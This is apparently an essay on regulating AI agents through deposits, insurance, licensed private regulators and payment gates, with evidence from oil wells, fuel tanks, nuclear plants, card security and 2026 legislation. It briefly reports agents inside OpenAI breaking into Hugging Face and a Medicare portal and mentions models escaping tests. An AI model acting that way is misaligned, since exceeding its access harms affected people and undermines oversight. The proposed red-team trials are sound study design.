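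About 15 percent of producers left the industry that year, up from 9 percent the year before. The rate was 28 percent among the smallest fifth of producers and stayed at 7 percent among the largest fifth. The number of wells that departing firms abandoned fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 percent, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig.

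The evidence on violations and blowouts is weaker because it mostly compares Texas before and after June 2001, without the staggered start. When Boomhower added neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51 percent. Recorded violations depend on inspectors finding them, but a general drop in inspections would probably have lowered the count for large firms too, and their count barely changed.

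A firm with 50 wells had to post a bond of only $50,000, or $1,000 a well, far less than the cost of plugging them. The bonds may have worked partly by screening out the worst drillers. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set premiums based on a driller's finances and safety record, and the drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. Companies with better records took over much of their production.

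Bonds have not solved the problem, though. Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells in April 2026, 37 percent more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. The number might be higher without bonds, but Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that bonds in 11 of 13 states would not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well.

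Well owners can also pass the liability on by selling. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman) found that low-revenue wells often go to low-revenue firms, and that the new owners are less likely to plug them. Enforcing the cleanup rules could bankrupt the firm and leave taxpayers with the bill, so some regulators don't enforce them, according to *Too Liable To Regulate* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). An AI operator could similarly sell its riskiest agent contracts to a shell company, so an evaluator should track the customers as well as the operator.

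### Insurance on underground fuel tanks

In 1988, the US government began requiring petrol stations and other owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay to clean up a leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each created a state fund that would pay for the cleanup instead. Owners typically paid $100 a year per tank, regardless of the tank's condition.

Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Private premiums depended on risk. One insurer later charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for an old single-walled one. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's switch.

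| | Sites with a leak, per 100 a year, 1990–94 | Same, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell everywhere as owners replaced old tanks to meet federal standards, but Michigan's leak rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues calculate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

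That figure holds only if Michigan's rate would otherwise have fallen by the same absolute amount as Illinois's. Michigan started with a higher rate, so it had more room to improve. If its rate had instead fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 without the switch. The switch would then have prevented roughly 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

About half the extra improvement came from Michigan sites that stayed open, where owners removed more tanks, especially old ones, than owners in the other two states did. The other half came from sites that closed. The closure rate was about the same in all three states, but the sites that closed in Michigan had been unusually leaky.

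Private insurance also gave owners a reason to hide leaks, since reporting one raised the next premium by 10 to 20 percent. Yin and colleagues doubt that hidden leaks explain the result, because failing to report a leak carried a fine of $11,000 a day, inspectors checked the site whenever an owner removed a tank, and buyers usually tested the soil before purchasing a station. These are good reasons, but nobody has counted the hidden leaks. A bigger limitation is that only one state switched, so some other change in Michigan could have contributed.

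The study shows what can happen when careful owners pay less for insurance. It compares two kinds of insurance, so it doesn't show that having insurance is safer than having none. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that insurance can work for small firms that don't have the assets to pay damages, even where fines and safety rules fail.

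### Insured factories in China

*New evidence of moral hazard* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2022) found that insurance had the opposite effect in China, using the fact that regions adopted pollution insurance policies at different times. Firms put significantly less effort into treating polluted water after their region adopted a policy. The decline was smaller where the government supervised firms strictly, which suggests that insurance needs a regulator alongside it. The study measured firms' effort to treat pollution, but it did not measure the resulting harm.

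Results from the city of Shenzhen are more encouraging. In *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, Cassidy, Wu and Zhang studied an insurance requirement for electroplating and circuit-board makers, comparing them with firms in other industries and a neighbouring city. Violations fell by 0.48 per firm a year, or 72 percent. Yet only about half the firms bought the insurance, and insured firms had about 0.09 more violations a year than uninsured ones.

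The requirement therefore seems to have reduced violations even though the policies made firms slightly less careful. One possible explanation is that uninsured firms expected to buy cover eventually and wanted a clean record to get a lower premium. An evaluator who compared only insured and uninsured firms in Shenzhen would have concluded that the requirement did harm.

### Safer drivers or safer driving

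The same comparison can make insurance look better than it is if careful firms are keener to join. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, separated the effect of who joins from the effect of monitoring on driving, using the monitored drivers mentioned in the section on insurance. They followed more than a million drivers, some of whom carried a tracking device for up to six months.

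While the monitoring device was in the car, drivers made 0.014 fewer claims per six-month period than similar drivers without it. After the device was removed, their claims rose by about 0.009 relative to the other group. Changed behaviour therefore explains 64 percent of the original gap, and the remaining 36 percent existed because safer drivers had volunteered. An insurer that attributed the whole gap to monitoring would overstate its effect by more than half.

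Adjusting for the days before the device was running gives the 30 percent improvement in behaviour mentioned earlier. But only 10 to 20 percent of new customers completed the programme, and the rest might have responded less. The improvement also ended when the monitoring did, so an operator that behaves well during a one-month audit may not behave as well afterwards.

### Nuclear power

Owners of American nuclear plants have been required to insure against a rare disaster for almost 70 years. In the 1950s, companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could cost more than any insurer would pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required owners of large reactors to buy as much liability insurance as the market offered, which was $60 million at the time. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the act capped total liability at the combined $560 million.

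In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with a charge that every reactor owner in the country must now pay after a large accident. Insurance covers the first $500 million per site, and owners can then owe up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. An accident that did $5 billion of harm would cost owners about $47 million for each of the country's roughly 95 reactors, so every owner has a reason to worry about safety at the worst-run plant.

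The cap weakens that incentive for the largest accidents. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at roughly ten times the $16 billion cap. The act also directs claims to the reactor owner's coverage, even if a supplier caused the accident. Trout thinks regulation by insurance works best with liability rules of this kind.

Insurers pooled their money to offer the cover and sent engineers to inspect the plants. An owner without insurance couldn't keep its licence, so the inspectors had some power. The inspections did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open, operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted. Operators at a plant in Ohio had dealt with a similar stuck valve 18 months earlier, but neither the insurers nor the federal regulator, the Nuclear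 Regulatory Commission (NRC), made sure that operators at other plants learned from it.

Little radiation escaped. The liability insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The owner's larger loss was the cleanup, which cost about $1 billion. Its property insurance covered $300 million of that.

The power companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. INPO sends engineers from other plants to inspect each plant about every two years and gives the plant a confidential grade. In 1980 the companies founded a mutual insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, initially to pay for replacement electricity during long shutdowns. It covers the owners' own losses, and commercial insurers still cover their liability. The mutual insures only INPO members and considers their INPO grades when it sets premiums.

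Nuclear plants then became much more reliable. A typical U.S. reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one in 1990. No U.S. commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

It is hard to know how much of this to credit to insurance. Every plant got the mutual, INPO and stricter federal rules at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. The NRC tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans, and stationed its own inspectors at every site. Owners also had a commercial reason to improve, because they can't sell electricity from a reactor that is shut down.

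Events at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, suggest that the regulator's power mattered a great deal. INPO's private inspectors had criticised the plant for years, but neither their criticism nor the price of insurance had been enough to fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing letter, and the company's top executives left.

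Insurance probably contributed most by making INPO membership hard to refuse and by giving each owner a stake in the others' safety, while the threat of closure came from the NRC.

### The card industry's security standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard is the closest example of a payment network enforcing a safety requirement. The main card networks agreed on it in 2004. It requires businesses that handle card numbers to encrypt them, limit who can see them and test their security. The networks enforce it by fining a merchant's bank, which passes the fine on to the merchant. The largest merchants need a yearly audit, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire.

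Some companies that passed the audit still had card data stolen. Heartland, a payment processor, passed in 2008, the same year thieves were stealing data on about 130 million cards from it. Target, a large retailer, passed in September 2013, two months before hackers began stealing 40 million card numbers.

In 2009 a Visa executive said that no breached company had been in compliance with the standard at the time of its breach. This is weak evidence that the standard works, because investigators search much harder for lapses after a breach and because lapses are common. Verizon, which audits companies against the standard, found that only 28 percent were fully compliant at interim checks in 2019, down from 55 percent in 2016. If 72 percent of companies are out of compliance at any moment, most breached companies will be too, even if the standard has no effect. A fairer test would send the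 same investigators to a random sample of companies that had not suffered a breach.

The switch to chip cards provides better evidence that making merchants bear losses can change their behavior. From October 2015, an American merchant without a chip reader generally had to bear the loss when a customer used a counterfeit copy of a chip card. Visa reported that by March 2019, counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87 percent at merchants that had upgraded. But chips don't protect online purchases. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Total fraud therefore rose, which an evaluation of in-person fraud alone would have missed. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chips did not cause all of the increase in remote fraud.

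### The ban on gambling payments

In 2006 Congress tried to stop unlawful online gambling with the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which barred gambling businesses from accepting payments for unlawful bets and required banks and card networks to adopt procedures for blocking those payments. Card payments were the easiest to block because the networks already used a special code for gambling merchants. Regulators exempted many banks that handle cheques and transfers, since those banks usually can't tell what a payment is for.

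The law had a large effect at first. PartyGaming, which ran the biggest poker site, left the American market, and its shares lost more than half their value in a day. Other sites stayed and evaded the payment block. In April 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of three large poker sites. They alleged that the sites had disguised deposits as purchases from fake online shops selling golf balls and jewellery, and that a small Utah bank had agreed to process gambling money in return for a $10 million investment. Offshore sites still take American bets, often in cryptocurrency.

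The block also stopped lawful payments. New Jersey legalised online gambling in 2013, but more than a year later its regulator reported that over half of Visa deposits and about a quarter of Mastercard deposits were still failing. The number of blocked payments is a poor measure of success because it includes payments for lawful bets and excludes payments for unlawful bets that went through another channel.

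### How similar are AI agents?

These industries differ from AI agents in ways that affect how far their results carry over.

| Setting | Is the harm visible? | Is the owner known? | How fast does the technology change? | Is there loss data? | How can firms avoid the scheme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas wells | Mostly | Yes, until it goes bankrupt | Slowly | Decades of records | Sell wells to a weaker firm |
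| Fuel tanks | Yes, after testing | Yes | Slowly | Thousands of leaks | Hide a leak |
| Cars | Yes | Yes | Slowly | Millions of claims | Refuse monitoring |
| Nuclear plants | Mostly | Yes | Slowly | Few accidents, many minor faults | Almost impossible |
| Card data | Often months later | Usually | Quickly | Many breaches | Hide lapses from the auditor |
| Online gambling | Often hidden | Often offshore | Quickly | Unreliable | Fake shops, cryptocurrency |
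| Agents that buy supplies | Usually, on a statement | Usually, if they pay by card | Within months | Some claims | Use another wallet |
| Agents that handle patient records | Often hidden | Not always | Within months | Very little | No payment to block |

The dental practice's purchasing agent is fairly similar to the fuel tanks because the customer can see the harm, the operator has a contract, and an insurer could collect useful claims data in a year or two. However, a developer can change an agent overnight, while a tank that passes inspection will be much the same next year. An agent that handles patient records is more like a merchant that stores card data, and one that buys from anonymous sellers in cryptocurrency can avoid a gate as easily as an offshore casino can. The large reductions in Texas and Michigan are therefore weak evidence that similar ones would follow in these cases.

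### A trial on agents

An insurer or payment network could test a scheme on purchasing agents now. It would randomly assign willing operators to three groups. In every group, testers posing as ordinary customers would try to get an unapproved order through.

1. The first group carries on as before, and its operators don't see their test results.
2. Operators in the second group receive their results but lose no money if they fail.
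3. Operators in the third group receive their results and forfeit part of a deposit if the approval step is missing.

Comparing the second and third groups would show what the money adds to the testing. After a year, operators in the first group would join the scheme too. If the testers found a fault that could cause serious harm, they would tell its operator at once, whichever group the operator was in.

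The main outcome should be the money customers lose to unapproved orders. Customers' card and bank statements would show these losses in the same way for all three groups, including losses from payments made outside the network. An outside evaluator should analyze every operator in its original group, even if it quits, so that the departure of careless operators doesn't look like an improvement. Operators that use the same model should be spread evenly across the groups, so that a bad update from the developer would affect each group about equally. The evaluator should publish the plan before the trial and the results afterwards.

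The number of operators a trial needs depends on how common losses are. Suppose half the operators have one loss a year per hundred customers and half have four, as in the insurance example, and each operator has 50 customers. If the full scheme cut losses by 30 percent, as monitoring did for drivers, a one-year trial would need about 170 operators in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If testing alone produced half of that reduction, the trial would need almost 600 operators in each group to detect the further reduction from the financial part of the scheme. Using records of losses from the year before would reduce the number of operators needed.

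The same method would be much harder to use for patient records. If 1 percent of operators have a leak each year and a scheme halves that, the trial needs about 4,700 operators in each group, and someone also has to discover the leaks. It would be better to give each agent some fake patient records and have testers try to extract them, since testers could make thousands of attempts with even a few hundred operators.

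## Bringing firms into the scheme and keeping them there

If joining a deposit scheme is optional, the firms that most need it have the strongest reason to stay out. Joining costs a careless firm more than a careful one, because the careless firm has to start paying for precautions or expect to lose its deposit. A trial with volunteers can't show how unwilling firms would behave, and those firms may cause most of the harm.

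### Who joins when nobody has to

Suppose two software firms sell purchasing agents to dental practices, and each makes $60,000 a year in profit. The safe firm already pays $10,000 a year for an outside security test, and the careless firm runs no test. A scheme offers both firms membership for a $50,000 deposit, which costs $4,000 a year to lock up at 8 percent. Each year, a member that skips the test has a 30 percent chance of forfeiting the deposit, and one that runs it has a 1 percent chance of losing the deposit by mistake.

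Joining costs the safe firm $4,500 a year. The careless firm's cheapest way to join is to start testing, which brings its cost to $14,500. Joining without testing would cost it $19,000 on average.

If customers can't tell the two firms apart and don't ask who is a member, joining brings in no business, so both firms stay out. The result changes as more of their profit depends on membership.

| Who demands membership | Profit lost by staying out | Safe firm | Careless firm |
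|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | Stays out | Stays out |
| A few large customers | $9,000 | Joins | Stays out |
| A platform that brings in half the profit | $30,000 | Joins | Joins and starts testing |
| The law | $60,000 | Joins | Joins and starts testing |

In the second row, members have a better safety record than outsiders, but the scheme hasn't prevented any losses, because the safe firm was testing anyway. The scheme only helps customers tell the firms apart, which may persuade more customers to insist on membership.

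Insurance at a flat premium instead attracts careless operators. If an insurer in the glove example charges everyone the average of $62.50 per customer, careless operators pay less than the $100 that each of their customers costs, and careful operators leave. The premium then has to rise to $100.

Reputation can also draw firms in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI developer Anthropic, says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence. This effect is plausible among developers competing for a few thousand researchers, but much less so for a small operator that nobody has heard of.

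### Who could demand membership

Large customers can act fastest. A hospital chain can require suppliers to be members in its next contract and check their certificates itself. But this protects only the chain's own purchases, and a single dental practice has too little bargaining power to do the same.

App stores and cloud platforms could reach thousands of operators at once and can remove an agent within minutes. But they earn money from the operators they would have to turn away, and some sell their own agents, so they could use a safety rule against competitors. Payment networks reach even more businesses, but can restrict only agents that need to pay or get paid.

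A legislature can reach firms that sell nothing and need no platform, and it can give them a right of appeal. An Illinois law signed in July requires yearly independent audits of the largest developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). However, legislation is slow and does not apply outside the legislature's jurisdiction.

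### Ways out

Even a compulsory scheme has exits, and each one defeats some instruments but not others.

| Way out | What still reaches it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model with no accountable developer | The operator's deposit and liability, and payment gates | A deposit or insurance from the developer |
| A foreign operator | Payment gates, escrow, and deposits held in the customer's country | Court judgments, if its assets are abroad |
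| An unchecked payment channel | Liability, and any deposit already posted | Payment gates |
| A thinly funded subsidiary | Deposits, an insurance requirement, a guarantee from the parent company | Liability alone |
| In-house use of a model | Liability, compulsory audits and insurance for the developer | Payment gates, escrow and pressure from customers |

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that anyone with the files can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power, and that the developer usually can't monitor how people use the model. He also argues that liability for developers of such models would amount to strict liability, because a developer can always guard a closed model better. If the developer is unknown or has dissolved, the scheme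 has to charge the operator. If the operator also uses false identities, only the cloud company or payment network serving it can do much.

When an AI operator is foreign, its victims may sue the wrong company. Ball's example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese startup marketed mainly to Westerners and that used models from China's Alibaba and America's Anthropic. Anthropic would be by far the easiest for an American victim to sue, however little it had to do with the harm. A deposit held in the victim's country avoids this, but the startup would post one only if it needed access to that market.

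Operators can also move payments to channels that nobody checks, as offshore casinos did after the American ban on gambling payments.

The simplest way for a domestic firm to avoid the scheme is to use a subsidiary. Suppose a software company puts its riskiest agents in a subsidiary with $10,000 in assets, and one of them leaks patient records, causing $2 million in harm. The patients can collect at most $10,000 in total unless a court holds the parent responsible, and American courts rarely do that without evidence of abuse. A deposit or insurance requirement prevents this if its size depends on the damage the agent can do rather than on the company's revenue, since the subsidiary may have almost no revenue.

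Of the ways a firm can avoid the scheme, in-house use has mattered most so far. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were running inside OpenAI, out of reach of customers and payment gates. Liability still applies to in-house use, and the Illinois law requires developers' safety plans to cover its risks, so an auditor can check those plans.

### Private regulators with a public licence

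A government that compels membership needs inspectors who understand the technology. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market for them in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. The regulators would compete on cost and on finding better ways to inspect.

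Ball keeps the licensed regulators but makes joining voluntary and rewards developers that join. A developer that passed a yearly audit couldn't be sued for harm its customers cause by misusing its model, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. He compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners don't compensate victims of telephone fraud. Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, including when a model escapes from a test.

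This reward is worth most to the developers that expect the most lawsuits, so it could attract the risky firms that a voluntary deposit scheme misses. But victims lose claims, and certified developers have one less reason to exceed the standard. If a $5 million filter would prevent $10 million of harm from misuse a year, a developer that has to pay for that harm will buy the filter, but a certified developer will buy it only if its regulator requires it. Ball suggests a milder version that limits the protection to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage.

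When California's SB 813 began in 2025, it offered an even broader reward. Its sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers, and Ball was a fellow there. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called the reward "near total immunity" for injuries and property damage. In its example, a company notices serious faults in certified driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway, and owes nothing when one kills a pedestrian.

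The bill's author agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. The bill still stalled in May 2025 and came back in January 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). The July version would have created a seven-member commission of experts to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI.

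Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker law on 9 September. The final text contains neither the immunity nor the commission (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A state agency must publish criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" by 2028, but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. That gives developers some reason to get audited, but probably not enough to persuade careless ones.

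From 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered auditors from checking compliance with state AI law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The law does not require anyone to get an audit.

### Competing on leniency

Like auditors, private regulators may win clients by being easy to satisfy. The Senate committee made this objection to SB 813, warning of a "race to the bottom" among certifiers.

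Hadfield and Clark answer that their regulators don't compete on how well they achieve public goals, because the government sets those goals and can take away the licence of a regulator that misses them. That could work for unapproved orders, which are common enough to count, but it can't work for catastrophes, which are so rare that a lenient regulator would look as good as a strict one until a disaster happened.

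Ball's answer is a collective penalty. If the government finds that a regulator has been negligent, it can revoke the regulator's licence, and every developer that regulator certified loses its protection. Suppose the protection is worth $30 million a year to a developer, a lenient regulator would save it $3 million a year, and the developer would lose a year of protection if its regulator's licence were revoked. The developer is then better off with a strict regulator only if the lenient one has more than a 10 percent chance of losing its licence that year. The risk won't be that high if the government rarely inspects. The government may also hesitate to revoke the licence of a regulator that certifies most of the industry, because all those developers would lose their protection at once. The most popular regulator would then be the safest choice, however lenient it was.

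The California law bans fees that depend on the result of an assessment, but it lets developers pay their own assessors, so a lenient assessor can still earn repeat business. Anthropic's policy framework from June 2026 suggests pooled funding for evaluators, which would help more if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator. Trout argues that the new schemes needlessly duplicate insurance, a mature industry that governments already know how to regulate. Insurers also have an advantage over licensed regulators because they pay part of the loss when they have been too lenient.

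### What compulsion costs

Compulsory membership is hardest on small firms because many of the costs are fixed. A $40,000 audit is 20 percent of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $200,000 and 0.2 percent for one that takes in $20 million. Small firms also pay more to borrow, so deposits cost them more. Locking up $50,000 costs $7,500 a year at 15 percent interest and $2,500 at 5 percent.

A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois spares small firms, but it also exempts a small firm whose agent can open a million patient records. Thresholds based on the computing power used for training have the reverse problem. Ball points out that the amount used at today's frontier soon becomes ordinary, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller developers. Requirements for operators would be better based on what their agents can access.

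A private company that enforces membership may also cut off lawful users, because it bears little of the resulting loss. Suppose an operator's agent spends $500,000 a year and the card network earns 0.2 percent of that, or $1,000. If the network sees a 1 percent chance that the agent will cause a scandal costing the network $200,000, it expects to lose $2,000 and drops the operator. The operator, which was 99 percent likely to be harmless, loses its whole $60,000 profit.

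A firm cut off from a payment network can wait years to get back in. In December 2010, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, a site that published leaked government documents, although no court had convicted it of anything. Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to resume payments in April 2013. A membership rule for AI agents should therefore require the network to give reasons for cutting off an agent, set a deadline for appeals, and let the agent keep making small payments in the meantime unless there is evidence of serious harm.

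### When a fine becomes a price

Financial penalties can also make a breach feel acceptable. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began charging 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centres rose over the following weeks and settled at about twice its earlier level, while the four centres without a fine had no such rise. Lateness stayed high even after the six centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks.

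The 10-shekel fine was small compared with the 1,400 shekels a month parents paid for day care and the 15 to 20 shekels an hour a babysitter cost. The deterrence condition explains why such a small fine didn't stop lateness, but not why lateness doubled. Perhaps parents had felt guilty about keeping the teacher waiting and now felt they were paying for a service. They may also have worried about a worse consequence, and the fine showed them that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen.

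The same could happen with safety tests. Suppose that of ten operators, eight run the $10,000 test because they think they should, and two skip it. A scheme then introduces a $1,000 fine for skipping. If the number who skip doubles, as lateness did, the scheme collects $4,000 in fines and two more agents go untested. Dropping the fine might not get those two operators to resume testing.

The study is a good argument against starting with a token fine and planning to raise it later. It isn't evidence against a $50,000 deposit that outweighs the gain from skipping the test, because it covered only ten day-care centres and tested only a small fine. A scheme can also suspend any operator that skips the test twice, to make clear that paying the fine doesn't buy permission.

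### The politics in late 2026

The pressure for compulsory rules in the United States now comes partly from the companies that would have to follow them. OpenAI supported both California laws, and OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the compulsory audits in Illinois. On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The plan would have developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and suggests that the government could block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Blocking a release, like a payment gate, would take effect before the harm occurs.

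*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself has adopted only a 14-day wait, on an experimental basis. The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 is roughly what one would expect from a voluntary scheme, because a developer that waits alone falls behind its rivals. A wait imposed on all American developers would leave their order unchanged but would shrink their lead over foreign ones.

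David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Some on the left have a similar worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The concern is reasonable, because a rule with high fixed costs would protect the largest developers from new competitors. But it is a better argument for changing who writes the standards and who pays the evaluators than for having no rules, which would also benefit the companies.

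Reports differ on how much support Amodei's plan has. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". A day later, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. A company could want limits of some kind and still dislike the ones Amodei proposes.

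The administration is the larger obstacle. On 19 November, President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026), but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Regulation does have some bipartisan support. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would make large frontier developers hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year.

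Until Congress acts, any legal requirement to participate will come from the states. Software trade groups complain that this creates conflicting rules, and they want fewer state-specific standards. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says a federal law should override state rules only on the specific safety functions it covers. If Congress overrode the states' audit rules without passing its own, the scheme would become voluntary again for frontier developers.
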